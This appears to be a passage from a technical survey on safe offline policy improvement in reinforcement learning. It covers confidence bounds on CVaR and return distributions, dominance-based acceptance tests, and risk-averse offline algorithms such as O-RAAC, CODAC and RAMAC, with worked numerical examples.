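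A t-test on the weighted returns bounds only the mean, and its bound of 54.4 is slightly worse than the band's 55.4 because it doesn't use the fact that F(80) must equal 1. In Chandak and colleagues' simulations, which included the diabetes task, the band was also competitive with a specialised bound on the mean, and it often needed a tenth as much data as a specialised bound on the variance. Bounding CVaR or the variance took more data than bounding the median. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter than the band, but they are approximate and hold for one quantity at a time.

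### Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound on CVaR

The CVaR formula above goes back to Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, who derived it for samples from the distribution itself, with the one-sided DKW margin ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Sort the returns from worst to best as Z₁, …, Z_n and let Z₀ = G_min. In the convention used here, the lower bound is

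CVaR(α) ≥ Z₀ + (1/α) Σ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) max(0, α − i/n − ε), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any δ up to 0.5. There is an easier way to read it when ε is below α. The bound takes the worst α share of episodes, replaces a share ε of them with the worst possible return, and fills the rest with the worst episodes in the sample:

CVaR(α) ≥ [ε × G_min + (α − ε) × (sample CVaR at level α − ε)]/α.

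For 1,000 episodes of the behaviour policy, ε is 0.039. The bound on the 10% CVaR counts 3.9% of episodes as hypothetical returns of 0, 2% as actual returns of 0 and 4.1% as returns of 40. These average 16.5, while the true value is 32. If ε is larger than α, as it is for logs of fewer than 150 episodes, the whole tail consists of hypothetical returns and the bound is G_min. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) also states its bound in terms of CVaR instead of sorted returns, and extends it to samples from a different variable whose distribution is within a known distance of the original.

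The imaginary episodes make G_min important. If a return of −1,000 were possible in principle, the same 1,000 episodes would give a bound of about −370, although no logged episode returned less than 0. The highest possible return, on the other hand, has no effect. The original paper got this point the wrong way round, and Thomas corrected it in the errata. (Its bounds are for losses, so there the limit that has no effect is the lowest loss.)

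Thomas and Learned-Miller compare their bounds with earlier ones by Brown. Switching from losses to returns turns an upper bound into a lower bound. Their upper bound on the CVaR of returns, which the behaviour policy needs, is always tighter than Brown's. Their lower bound, which the candidate needs, was tighter in most of their experiments, but it can be looser when α is small because its margin grows with 1/α, compared with 1/√α for Brown's. Brown's version also requires continuous returns with known upper and lower limits.

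Their bound applies directly to the behaviour policy, whose episodes all count equally. For the candidate, Chandak and colleagues keep the CVaR formula but replace the DKW curve with the one from the key points.

### The acceptance rule

Let U be the upper curve for the candidate's F and L the lower curve for the behaviour policy's F. Each curve may fail with probability at most δ/2. U describes the worst candidate consistent with the data, and L describes the best behaviour policy consistent with the data. Both are computed from test episodes that were not used to choose the candidate.

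| Criterion | Accept the candidate if |
|---|---|
| Mean | the mean of U is at least the mean of L |
| Quantile at α | the α-quantile of U is at least that of L |
| CVaR at α | the CVaR of U at α is at least that of L |
| Second-order dominance | the area under U up to x is at most the area under L up to x, at every x |
| First-order dominance | U(x) ≤ L(x) at every x |

Otherwise the behaviour policy stays in place. The probability of wrongly accepting a candidate is at most δ, for every row of the table:

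1. The probability that U or L fails is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ. This is true even though both curves come from the same episodes, because adding the probabilities doesn't require independence.
2. If neither fails, F_π(x) ≤ U(x) and L(x) ≤ F_β(x) at every x.
3. Lowering a distribution function everywhere never lowers its mean, any quantile or any CVaR. The candidate's true value is therefore at least U's, and the behaviour policy's true value is at most L's. For second-order dominance, the area under F up to x is the average shortfall S(x), and the same ordering holds for the areas.
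4. So if the rule accepts and neither curve has failed, the criterion holds. A wrong acceptance requires a failed curve.

The candidate is random because it depends on the training data, but the argument holds for each possible training set, and so it holds on average over all of them. The same event covers every row at once, so a user who looks at the results for all five criteria before deciding which to report keeps the guarantee.

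*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early paper on the Seldonian framework, treats means in the same way. It uses t-tests to compute an upper bound for the behaviour policy and a lower bound for each of l candidates, and divides δ by l + 1 so that all the bounds hold simultaneously.

### Estimating the difference directly

Two separate curves waste data. The rule only needs to know whether F_π(x) is below F_β(x), and both are averages over the same log:

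F_π(x) = E_β[w × 1{G ≤ x}] and F_β(x) = E_β[1{G ≤ x}].

Subtracting one from the other gives

F_π(x) − F_β(x) = E_β[(w − 1) × 1{G ≤ x}].

The analyst can compute (w − 1) × 1{G ≤ x} for each episode and put one confidence bound on the average. For the candidate with 20% B and 80% C, the weights of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4. At x = 40, an episode contributes −1 if the old policy chose A and the return was 40 (30% of episodes), +3 if it chose C and the return was 40 (8%), and 0 otherwise. The average is −0.30 + 0.24 = −0.06, which equals the candidate's probability of a return of at most 40 minus the old policy's, 0.34 − 0.40.

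The standard deviation of these contributions is 1.01. A one-sided 95% bound with the normal approximation reaches 0 when 1.645 × 1.01/√n = 0.06, or at about 760 episodes. With separate intervals for the candidate and the behaviour policy, each interval gets half of δ and the margins add up. The standard deviations are 1.09 for the candidate and 0.49 for the behaviour policy, so the requirement becomes 1.96 × (1.09 + 0.49)/√n = 0.06, or about 2,700 episodes. Both figures are for a log that matches the true probabilities exactly, so about half of all logs of that size would still fail. The direct estimate needs about 1,750 episodes for 80% of logs to pass.

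The saving arises because the direct estimate doesn't split δ or add two worst cases that rarely occur together. It also benefits when the two estimates err in the same direction, for example when a log with unusually many forties raises both.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses held-out data to compute a lower bound directly on the new policy's mean minus the baseline's, and accepts the new policy if the bound is above 0. It tests k candidates in turn, allowing each test an error probability of δ/k.

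For first-order dominance, the direct version also avoids dividing δ among the key points. Suppose dominance fails at some return x₀, so the true difference there is positive. The test accepts only if the upper bound on the difference is at most 0 at every return, so it can wrongly accept only if the bound at x₀ fails, which has probability at most δ. Because x₀ doesn't depend on the log, the bound at every point can use the full 5%.

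That argument needs a bound at every possible return, which is easy when there are only four. When returns are continuous, the analyst can take neighbouring key points κ < κ′ and compare F_π at κ′ with F_β at κ. For any x between them, F_π(x) ≤ F_π(κ′) and F_β(x) ≥ F_β(κ), so it is enough to bound the average of w × 1{G ≤ κ′} − 1{G ≤ κ}. This requirement is stricter because the behaviour policy's term leaves out episodes that return between κ and κ′.

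Other criteria fit the same scheme. Replacing the indicator with G gives the difference in means, and replacing it with max(0, x − G) gives the difference in shortfall, S(x). CVaR needs one more step because it isn't an average over all episodes. Let q be the behaviour policy's α-quantile. Then CVaR_β(α) = q − S_β(q)/α, while CVaR_π(α) is at least q − S_π(q)/α, since CVaR is the maximum of this expression over all thresholds. The candidate's CVaR is therefore no lower than the behaviour policy's if its shortfall below q is no higher. Because q is estimated from the log, the test must check every threshold in a confidence interval for q, and that interval uses part of δ.

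### Why strict dominance needs a tolerance

At x = 40 and x = 60, the same candidate is better than the old policy by 0.06 and 0.12, so the range from 40 up can pass the strict test if the log is long enough. From 0 to just below 40, both distribution functions equal 0.02. The true difference there is 0, and the upper bound stays above 0 however many episodes the log contains, so this part of the range can't pass.

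This does not show up in a calculation with the normal approximation. Only B returns 0 in the example, and B's weight is 1, so every contribution at x = 0 is 0. The sample variance is then also 0, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0 after any number of episodes, and a t-test would accept the candidate at any confidence level.

That confidence is unjustified, because the analyst doesn't know that C never returns 0. Each zero from C would contribute +3. If none of n episodes returns 0, the probability of a zero could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, so the difference could be as high as about 9/n, or 0.009 with 1,000 episodes. Separate normal intervals leave a larger gap, 0.017.

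A better test statistic cannot close the gap, because of the nearly identical distributions that Baíllo and colleagues describe. If C returned 0 once in a billion episodes, a valid test would have to reject it for at least 95% of logs. But a log of 1,000 episodes would almost always look the same as it does now, so the test must reject the original C almost as often.

With a tolerance of 0.01 at x = 0, which lets the candidate's share of zeros be up to one percentage point higher than the old policy's, about 900 episodes are enough. A tolerance of 0.002, a tenth of the old policy's rate, requires about 4,500. The rule and the proof stay the same, except that "at most the tolerance" replaces "at most 0". As with the lower limit in restricted dominance, the user should fix the tolerance before seeing the test data.

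The loss ζ in SPIBB's guarantee is the equivalent for means. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) includes such a loss in its definition of safe policy improvement.

The tolerance isn't always necessary. "Always C" never returns 0, so its 10% CVaR is 40, compared with 32 for the old policy. With separate bounds and a log that matches the true probabilities, the strict CVaR rule accepts it from about 1,450 episodes. A strict criterion works when the candidate is clearly better wherever the criterion applies. But candidates from a search tend to only just meet the constraint, because the search raises the share of B until the constraint binds.

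### How much of this test exists in print

Chandak and colleagues left policy improvement to future work in 2021, and no published method seems to run the complete test above. Its data split and fallback to the old policy come from High Confidence Policy Improvement, its reweighted F̂ and key-point band from Chandak and colleagues, its CVaR formula from Thomas and Learned-Miller, and its direct difference from tests of means.

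The closely related *StepCOPS* (2026) certifies the lower tail when choosing among language-model policies. Its certificate applies to a score computed on data from the behaviour policy, and does not guarantee that the deployed policy's return has an equally high 10% quantile. The paper checks that condition with new rollouts, but calls the result "diagnostic support only" because the policies were selected and both quantiles are estimates.

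The selection results are still encouraging. In one simulated running task, the policy chosen for its lower tail had an estimated 10% CVaR of 3,700, compared with 2,800 for the policy chosen for its estimated mean. Policies chosen for their lower tail had the higher estimated CVaR in all six environments the paper tabulates, but these are estimates for selected policies, not guarantees.

### A certificate that can return "unresolved"

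Two other methods from 2026 certify tail risk without comparing the candidate with an old policy. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) requires the total discounted cost of an episode to stay below a limit d with at least a stated probability. This bounds the distribution function F at a single point.

The certificate works backwards through the episode, like the recursive F in the previous section. It adds the remaining cost budget to the state because the probability of overspending depends on it. To keep the number of states finite, it rounds the budget down to a grid and each cost up. On a grid of 0.1, a budget of 1 is 10 units and a cost of 0.42 rounds up to 5. This rounding can overstate the risk but never understate it.

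Lu and Yi estimate the transition probabilities from samples. For every state and action, they construct a set of distributions that plausibly includes the true one, and at each backward step they use the distribution in that set that makes overspending most likely. If every set contains the true distribution, the result is an upper bound on the violation probability. This bound holds for every policy in the class at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, because the sets describe the environment and not any particular policy. The method therefore doesn't need a held-out test set, unlike the acceptance test above.

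The algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose bound is below the allowed probability by a safety margin. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved". Another version by Lu and Yi trains a policy by policy gradient, then tests it on new episodes. It accepts the policy if the observed violation rate plus ρ/2 is at most the allowed rate, and otherwise returns "unresolved". With one constraint, a 5% failure probability and ρ = 0.05, the test needs about 2,950 new episodes. If the allowed rate is 15%, the observed rate must be 12.5% or lower.

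A policy that fails the test may still be fine, but the data don't prove it, so "Unresolved" is a more accurate name for this result than "No Solution Found".

They tested the first version on a simulated power network with one battery, where the discounted overload could exceed its limit in at most 15% of episodes. This version returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per state-action pair, and found the best allowed policy in all 60 with 5,000. A baseline that limited the average cost strictly enough to guarantee the same 15% returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with perfect knowledge, the baseline's return was about 0.2% lower (4.455 against 4.464), so its main disadvantage in this experiment was the amount of data it needed.

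For safe policy improvement, one problem is that the method fixes the limit and the allowed probability in advance instead of taking them from an existing policy's distribution. A user could set the allowed probability to a lower confidence bound on the old policy's own violation rate, but would have to repeat this at many limits to approximate dominance. The main guarantee also assumes that the learner can draw the same number of transitions from every state and action on request, whereas a log contains few or none for actions that the old policy rarely took. The guarantee further requires that each action has only a few possible next states and that a solver can find the best certified policy.

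### Distance from a safe reference

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, do compare whole distributions. They measure how far a policy's cost distribution q is from a reference p that the user considers safe. For a function h that scores how bad a total cost C is, they prove

E_q[h(C)] ≤ E_p[h(C)] + B × SD(q, p),

where B is a constant that depends on h and p. SD is the Stein discrepancy. It uses a family of functions whose average under p is exactly 0, and takes the largest average that any of them, suitably scaled, has under q. The computation needs samples from q and the slope of p's log density, so there is no need to estimate q's density or fit a curve to its rare events.

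Before the comparison, SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps it at 1. The reference has a lump of probability at 0 for episodes with no cost, another at 1 for violations, and a smooth density in between. During training, the algorithm computes the right-hand side from recent episodes, with an adjustable weight λ in place of B. If the result is within the risk budget, it updates the policy to raise the reward; otherwise, it updates the policy only to reduce the cost.

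Chemingui and colleagues trained on simulated navigation tasks with six random seeds. CPO, one of the baselines, limits the average cost, and EVO models the extreme tail explicitly. The table shows the share of episodes within the cost limit over the last fifth of training and the average return of those episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1: within limit | PointGoal1: return | CarGoal1: within limit | CarGoal1: return |
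|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 26% | 22.9 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 100% | 3.2 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 100% | 12.7 |

SteinGate kept to the limit as reliably as EVO and earned three to four times the return. However, passing the gate is only limited evidence that a particular policy meets the limit, because the gate compares the estimate with the budget without adding a margin for sampling error. Some runs used as few as 8 cost samples per update. If an event doesn't occur in 8 independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is still 31%. The theorem that covers policy updates also requires λ to be large enough relative to the size of each update.

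Replacing the user's reference with the old policy's distribution would not turn SteinGate into a test for dominance. At the two lumps, its penalty is one-sided, so a policy isn't penalized for having fewer violations or more cost-free episodes than the reference. Between the lumps, the penalty is an ordinary distance, so it penalizes a policy even for moving episodes from high costs to low ones. The gate might therefore reject a change that a dominance test would accept. The method also needs new episodes from each policy it checks, which a user with only a log can't collect.

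## Training a candidate that can pass the test

Before the acceptance test, a learning algorithm has to propose a candidate policy from the training part of the log. This is easy in the three-action example, where the main open question is how often to pick B. Controlling a walking robot or planning a course of drug treatment is harder, because the actions are continuous and there may be hundreds of decisions. For such tasks, offline methods that target the lower tail usually combine a network that predicts the quantiles of the return, an objective based on the low quantiles, and a restriction that keeps the new policy close to the actions in the log.

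### Learning the quantiles

These methods train two neural networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts the return that follows an action. The actor is the policy, and it learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. An ordinary critic predicts the average return, while a distributional critic predicts a quantile q for any level τ. It learns q by minimising an error equal to τ times the gap when a return is above q and 1 − τ times the gap when a return is below q.

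For the behaviour policy in the example, with τ = 0.1, raising q from 40 to 41 adds 0.9 to the error in the 40% of episodes that return 40 or less and subtracts 0.1 in the other 60%, so the average error rises by 0.30. Lowering q from 40 to 39 adds 0.1 in 98% of episodes and subtracts 0.9 in the 2% that return 0, so the average rises by 0.08. The average error is therefore lowest at q = 40, which is the 10% quantile.

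When episodes are long, the critic learns from single logged steps. Its target is the reward plus γ times the quantile it predicts for the next state and the action the actor would take there. Averaging the predicted quantiles over levels from 0 to α gives a predicted CVaR, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise this CVaR.

This goes wrong when the actor chooses an action that isn't in the log. The critic has no data on that action and may greatly overestimate its value. The actor then shifts towards it, and the error spreads to earlier states through the critic's training targets.

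### Keeping the actor near the data

O-RAAC, the offline version of Armengol Urpí and colleagues' risk-averse algorithm, builds each action from two parts. A generator network trained to imitate the logged actions proposes an action, and the actor adds a limited correction chosen to raise the predicted CVaR. On logs from a half-trained hopping robot, O-RAAC reached a 10% CVaR of 1,416, while the same algorithm without the imitation part reached 71.

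Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, put the restraint in the critic instead. Their algorithm, CODAC, extends the penalty of Conservative Q-Learning from the average return to every quantile. The critic minimises its usual error plus

λ × (average predicted quantile for actions the actor favours − average predicted quantile for logged actions).

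With a squared error, each update lowers all the quantiles of an action by the same amount, λc₀/2, where c₀ = (π − β̂)/β̂ and β̂ is the action's frequency in the log. For an actor that always picks B, c₀ is 4 for B and −1 for A and C. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a constant that makes every value positive. Adding 2 gives 6 for B and 1 for A and C.

Suppose the log has 50 episodes and contains no zeros. The critic puts all of B's quantiles at 80 and C's 10% CVaR at 40. With λ = 2, the penalty lowers these figures to 74 and 39, so B still looks much better. C overtakes B only when λ exceeds 16, and B's predicted 10% CVaR falls to its true value of 0 only at λ ≈ 27. The penalty depends on how often an action appears in the log, not on how dangerous it is, so λ has to be large enough to account for bad outcomes that are missing from the log.

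Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, argue that O-RAAC's limited correction can still produce actions unlike any in the log. If the logged actions lie on a thin ring, for example, even a small step away from the ring ends in a region without data. Their actor has no correction step. It is a generative model, usually a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several steps and can reproduce separate clusters of actions. The actor minimises

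behaviour-cloning loss − η × predicted CVaR,

where the behaviour-cloning loss measures how badly the actor reproduces the logged actions and η sets the weight of the tail.

Fukazawa and colleagues illustrate this with a one-decision problem whose actions are points on a plane. 80% of the logged actions lie on a ring and earn about 9, but carry a 5% chance of losing 40. The other 20% lie near the centre and earn about 5. Methods that maximise the average return learned to choose actions on the ring, and O-RAAC chose many actions in the empty space between the ring and the centre. The diffusion version of RAMAC learned to choose actions near the centre.

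That policy would pass a test of 10% CVaR but fail a test of dominance. The centre's 10% CVaR is about 4.5, compared with about −9.6 for the behaviour policy. The ring averages 9 − 0.05 × 40 = 7, so the behaviour policy averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, while the centre averages 5. This lower average rules out both kinds of dominance.

### How the trained policies compare with the data

Most tests of these methods use simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of logs for offline learning. The robots' movements are deterministic, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties to the rewards. The running robot loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step above a speed limit. The walking and hopping robots lose 30 or 50 points with the same probability when they lean too far, and the episode ends if they lean twice that far. "Medium" logs come from a half-trained agent and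 "expert" logs from a fully trained one.

| Log | 10% CVaR: behaviour policy | 10% CVaR: O-RAAC | Mean: behaviour policy | Mean: O-RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, medium | 9 | 214 | 344 | 331 |
| Walker, medium | −56 | 751 | 727 | 1,282 |
| Hopper, medium | 674 | 1,416 | 1,068 | 1,482 |
| Runner, expert | 100 | 595 | 727 | 1,180 |
| Walker, expert | 1,028 | 1,172 | 1,894 | 2,006 |
| Hopper, expert | 827 | 980 | 1,211 | 1,385 |

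The learned policy has a higher CVaR than the behaviour policy on every log and a higher mean on all but one. This is encouraging, but the behaviour policy's figures come from applying the new penalties to logged data, not from running the policy again. The result also depends on the training objective. When Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained for the 25% CVaR instead, the 10% CVaR on the expert walker log was 670, well below the behaviour policy's 1,028, so a test that compares CVaR at the 10% level should reject that policy.

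Ma and colleagues used a navigation task in which the quickest way to the goal crosses a marked region that occasionally triggers a large penalty. The log recorded everything an agent did while learning to maximize its average return. The table compares the trained agent with two versions of CODAC, one trained for the average return and one for the 10% CVaR.

| Policy | Mean | Median | 10% CVaR | Steps in the risky region |
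|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that collected the data | −7.69 | −3.82 | −49.9 | 94 |
| CODAC, average return | −8.60 | −4.05 | −51.96 | 108.3 |
| CODAC, 10% CVaR | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.73 | 0 |

The CVaR version learned to avoid the region completely, which the agent that produced the data had not done. It has a better mean and a much better tail than that agent, but a lower median, because the detour takes longer on ordinary runs. So it would pass a test of the mean or the 10% CVaR but fail a test of first-order dominance. Strictly speaking, the behaviour policy is the mixture of all the agent's versions during training, which probably did worse than the trained agent.

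Fukazawa and colleagues report no results for the behaviour policy, so it is unknown whether the policies they trained with RAMAC improve on it. The diffusion version of RAMAC had the best 10% CVaR on five of six robot tasks. On logs that mix medium and expert data, it had a mean return of 917 and a CVaR of 805 with the runner, but 131 and −167 with the hopper, where O-RAAC had 714 and 375. In an appendix with a different evaluation schedule, it had the best CVaR on only one of six tasks. Each CVaR in the main comparison is the average of about the five worst returns from 50 episodes.

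Results for the same method can also differ greatly between papers. Ma and colleagues measured a mean return of 1,551 for CODAC on the log of a hopper's whole learning history up to the half-trained stage. Fukazawa and colleagues measured −48, apparently on the same log and with nearly the same penalty rule. Differences in tuning could explain much of that gap. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence that a method will produce an acceptable candidate on a new log.

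### Risk over the whole episode and risk at every step

At every step, O-RAAC, CODAC and RAMAC apply CVaR to the return from that step onwards. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) call this an iterative risk measure, as opposed to a static one, which applies to the return of the whole episode. Training with one does not generally produce the best policy for the other.

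An example episode has two steps. The first gives a reward of 80 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, whatever the policy does. In the second, the policy chooses between a certain reward of 20 and a gamble that gives 40 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise.

A policy that applies the 15% CVaR at the second step compares 20 with the gamble's (0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 40)/0.15 = 13.3, so it always takes the sure payment. Over the whole episode, the comparison is different:

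| Policy at the second step | Mean return | 15% CVaR of the whole return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the sure 20 | 92 | 46.7 |
| Always gamble | 108 | 50.7 |
| Gamble after 0, sure 20 after 80 | 93.6 | 57.3 |

After a first payment of 0, the episode is certain to be among the worst 15%, so only its average matters and the gamble is better. After a first payment of 80, losing the gamble would put the episode in the worst 15%, so the sure payment is better. Moghimi and Ku note that policies trained with a static measure generally become more cautious after a good start.

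An acceptance test compares distributions of whole returns, so it checks the static 15% CVaR. Training a candidate by applying the 15% CVaR at each step optimizes a different measure, even though the user may call both "15% CVaR". If the behaviour policy always gambled, such a candidate would lower both the mean and the static 15% CVaR, and the test should reject it however long the log is.

The difference can grow with the length of the episode. A third variant, the dynamic risk measure, applies CVaR recursively. At each step, it takes the CVaR of that step's reward plus the risk value computed for the steps after it. Over two steps at the 10% level, this can amount to averaging only the worst 1% of episodes, and each further step can shrink that fraction.

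To train for the whole episode, the actor has to know how the episode has gone so far. Moghimi and Ku add two numbers to the state: the discounted reward collected up to now and the discount that applies to the next reward. For CVaR, their algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Take the critic's estimate of the whole return distribution and read off its α-quantile, q.
2. Train the actor to maximise the average of q − max(0, q − G)/α, which means reducing the average shortfall below q.

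In the two-step example, training starts from the policy that always takes the sure 20, whose 15% quantile is 100. After a first payment of 0, the average shortfall below 100 is 80 with the sure payment and 64 with the gamble. After a first payment of 80, the average shortfall is 0 with the sure payment and 2 with the gamble. The actor therefore learns to gamble only after a 0, which is the best policy in the table. The new policy's 15% quantile is still 100, so the algorithm stops.

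The same procedure works for any spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the return's quantiles that never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one. CVaR is one such measure, and a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR is another. Second-order dominance holds exactly when the candidate is no worse on any spectral measure, because each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Training on one spectral measure improves the candidate on that measure but may make it worse on others.

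For offline training, Moghimi and Ku either limit the policy's distance from the behaviour policy or penalise it for departing from logged actions. The table compares training the penalised version for the mean with training it for a weighted sum of mean and CVaR. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The drug-treatment task simulates 1,000 days of HIV therapy and uses the 10% CVaR, while the robot tasks use medium logs and the 20% CVaR.

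| Task | Trained for the mean: mean | CVaR | Trained for mean and CVaR: mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 71.8 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| Runner | 52.8 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 38.6 |
| Hopper | 68.3 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 43.4 |
| Walker | 86.3 | 69.8 | 88.7 | 81.9 |

Training for the tail improved the tail on two tasks and worsened it on the other two. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the low quantiles, which are estimated from the fewest samples, are too noisy in the harder tasks. Ma and colleagues saw a similar result on the medium walker log, where CODAC reached a CVaR of 902 when trained for the 10% CVaR and 1,159 when trained for the mean. It makes sense to train a candidate for the mean as well, and to choose between the two candidates on training data before using the test set.

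Training a policy to improve the tail of its return distribution can lower its mean return. In an experiment on real market prices, Moghimi and Ku trained policies that divide money between US shares, gold and cash, and evaluated them on later years. The policy trained for the mean scored 100 on the mean and 0.8 on the 20% CVaR, while the one trained only for CVaR scored 87 and 33. The standard deviation of that 33 across training runs was 41, so a single run could easily have produced a policy with no better tail than the one trained for the mean.

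### A bound on the candidate alone is not a comparison

CODAC has the strongest statistical guarantee of these methods. Ma and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the critic's predicted quantiles are simultaneously at or below the true quantiles of the policy being evaluated. The predicted mean and CVaR are therefore lower bounds too.

A lower bound on the candidate's return quantiles doesn't show that the candidate is as good as the old behaviour policy. Suppose the candidate's true 10% CVaR is 25, the critic predicts 20, and the behaviour policy's 10% CVaR is 32. The critic's prediction is a valid lower bound, but the candidate still fails the criterion. An acceptance test could compare the lower bound with an upper bound on the behaviour policy's quantiles.

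Even for that purpose, the conditions are demanding. The penalty has to exceed an error term,

Δ = (1/ζ) √((5|S|/n) ln(4|S||A|/δ)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is how often the log contains the action in that state, and ζ is a lower limit on the density of returns. The density must be positive over the whole range, which excludes the three-action example, since its returns take only four values. If its returns were spread over 0 to 80 instead, 1/ζ would be at least 80. With one state, three actions and δ = 0.05, bringing Δ down to 8 points would then take about 2,740 occurrences of each action.

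The proof also assumes a critic that can represent any distribution, which a neural network can only approximate. In practice, CODAC's predictions were cautious but could be far too low. On two walker logs, it predicted a 10% CVaR of 60 and −128, while simulated episodes gave 86 and 265. O-RAAC's predictions were too high. On one log, its critic predicted an average return of about 770,000, when the true figure was 118. Ma and colleagues also tuned λ by running policies in the environment, which a user with only a log can't do.

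Fukazawa and colleagues prove something about actions instead of returns. In any state, the share of the actor's actions that the behaviour policy never takes is at most

1 − exp(−D), with D = Σₐ β(a) ln(β(a)/π(a)),

and behaviour cloning reduces D. If the actor moves 10% of its probability to a new action and shrinks all the others in proportion, D = −ln 0.9 and the bound is exactly 10%. But D also rises when the actor drops a logged action. A policy that picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76 takes only logged actions, and the bound still allows up to 71% new ones. Dropping A altogether makes D infinite. In the example, the best policies that pass a dominance test do exactly that, so a strong cloning term pulls the actor away from them.

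Each percentage point of new actions can lower the 10% CVaR in that state by a tenth of the range of returns, or 8 points in the example. Fukazawa and colleagues say they offer no finite-sample guarantee. Moghimi and Ku prove that each round of their algorithm does at least as well as the previous one on the chosen risk measure, but their convergence proof covers only small problems in which the learner can keep interacting with the environment. O-RAAC has no comparable guarantee. None of these results compares the new policy with the behaviour policy on an offline log, so all four methods still need the held-out test.

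### Putting the comparison into the training problem

Training could also target the criterion directly by maximising the mean subject to dominance over the behaviour policy. Haskell and Jain showed that this problem becomes a linear program when the environment's probabilities are known. Its variables are the long-run shares of time that the policy spends on each action in each state. The average reward and the average shortfall below any threshold are both weighted sums of these shares, so the objective and every constraint are linear.

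In the three-action example, let a, b and c be the shares of the actions. The program is to maximise 50a + 72b + 56c subject to a + b + c = 1 and one constraint for each threshold:

- at 40: 4b ≤ 0.8
- at 60: 10a + 6b + 8c ≤ 8.8
- at 80: 30a + 8b + 24c ≤ 24.4

The solution is b = 0.2 and c = 0.8, with a mean of 59.2, as found earlier by hand. Only the constraint at 40 binds.

Haskell and Jain constrain single-step rewards instead of episode returns, and the two constraints can differ a lot when episodes have more than one step. Suppose each episode has two steps. One policy gets a reward of 40 at both steps in half of its episodes and 0 at both steps in the other half. Another gets 40 at one step and 0 at the other in every episode. Both policies get 40 at half of their steps, so the constraint treats them as equal. But the first policy's return is either 0 or 80, while the second's is always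 40, which every risk-averse person prefers.

Adding the reward so far to the state solves this problem here too, because the last state then includes the final total. A grid with 25 states and 100 possible totals becomes a problem with 2,500 states. The extra states need no extra data, since the running total can be computed from the rewards. But the probabilities are still estimated from a log, and the solution of a linear program lies at the limit of what the constraints allow, so a small error in the probabilities can mean that the policy actually violates a constraint.

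*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) handles constraints on the whole episode without a known model of the environment. A limit on average cost permits a policy that is overly careful most of the time and occasionally catastrophic, so the method instead limits the average of a function of the total cost C, such as the amount by which it exceeds a budget, max(0, C − budget). The policy receives the budget and the running total cost as inputs, so the user can change the budget after training.

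The algorithm maximises reward minus a multiplier times the excess. It regularly runs new episodes, raising the multiplier if the average excess is above a small tolerance and lowering it if not. On a simulated driving task, the version with a limit on average cost often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than double. The version that penalises the excess brought the average excess close to zero and lost relatively little reward.

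This excess is the counterpart, at a single threshold, of the shortfall that defines second-order dominance. A user could therefore replace the limit on cost with one constraint per threshold x, requiring the average of max(0, x − G) to be no higher than the behaviour policy's average, which can be computed from the log. Together, these constraints would enforce approximate dominance over the old policy. Training would still need new episodes unless an offline critic replaced them.

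The example shows a weakness of multipliers. With the constraint at 40 and a multiplier λ, action B is worth 72 − 4λ and action C is worth 56. The actor always picks B if λ is below 4 and always picks C if λ is above 4. A method that adjusts λ step by step can switch between the two, and may end training with "always B".

A candidate that only just meets the constraint is also hard to certify, as in the earlier example with a 20% share of B. Training with a stricter limit than the test uses leaves a margin. With B at 10% and C at 90%, zeros occur in 1% of episodes instead of 2%, and the candidate is better than the behaviour policy at every return below 80. With a long enough log, the test can confirm this without any tolerance, but the mean return falls by 1.6 points, from 59.2 to 57.6.

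### Mixing the candidate with the behaviour policy

High Confidence Policy Improvement searches among mixtures of the old policy and a new one, which makes failed tests less common when the criterion is the mean. Mixing helps less with the stricter criteria. Suppose the policy is chosen at random at the start of each episode, with probability m for the candidate and 1 − m for the old policy. The mixture's distribution function then differs from the old one by m × (F_π − F_β). Mixing shrinks the differences without changing their signs, so a candidate that violates strict dominance still violates it after mixing.

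The same is true of CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the two CVaRs. Mixing "always B" into the behaviour policy gives a 10% CVaR of 32(1 − m), which is below 32 for any m above 0. If the user tolerates a 2-point drop in CVaR, m can be at most 1/16, and the mean rises by one point, to 56.6. With the same tolerance, a candidate trained with the constraint reaches a mean of 60.

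Mixing the old policy with a candidate that passes a CVaR test can even produce a policy that fails it. Suppose the old policy returns 0 in 5% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so its 10% CVaR is 50, and the candidate always returns 51. An even mixture returns 0 in 2.5% of episodes and 51 in half of them, so its 10% CVaR is (0.075 × 51)/0.1 ≈ 38, lower than that of either policy alone. Dominance tests avoid this problem because mixing a dominating candidate with the old policy always produces a policy that dominates the old one.

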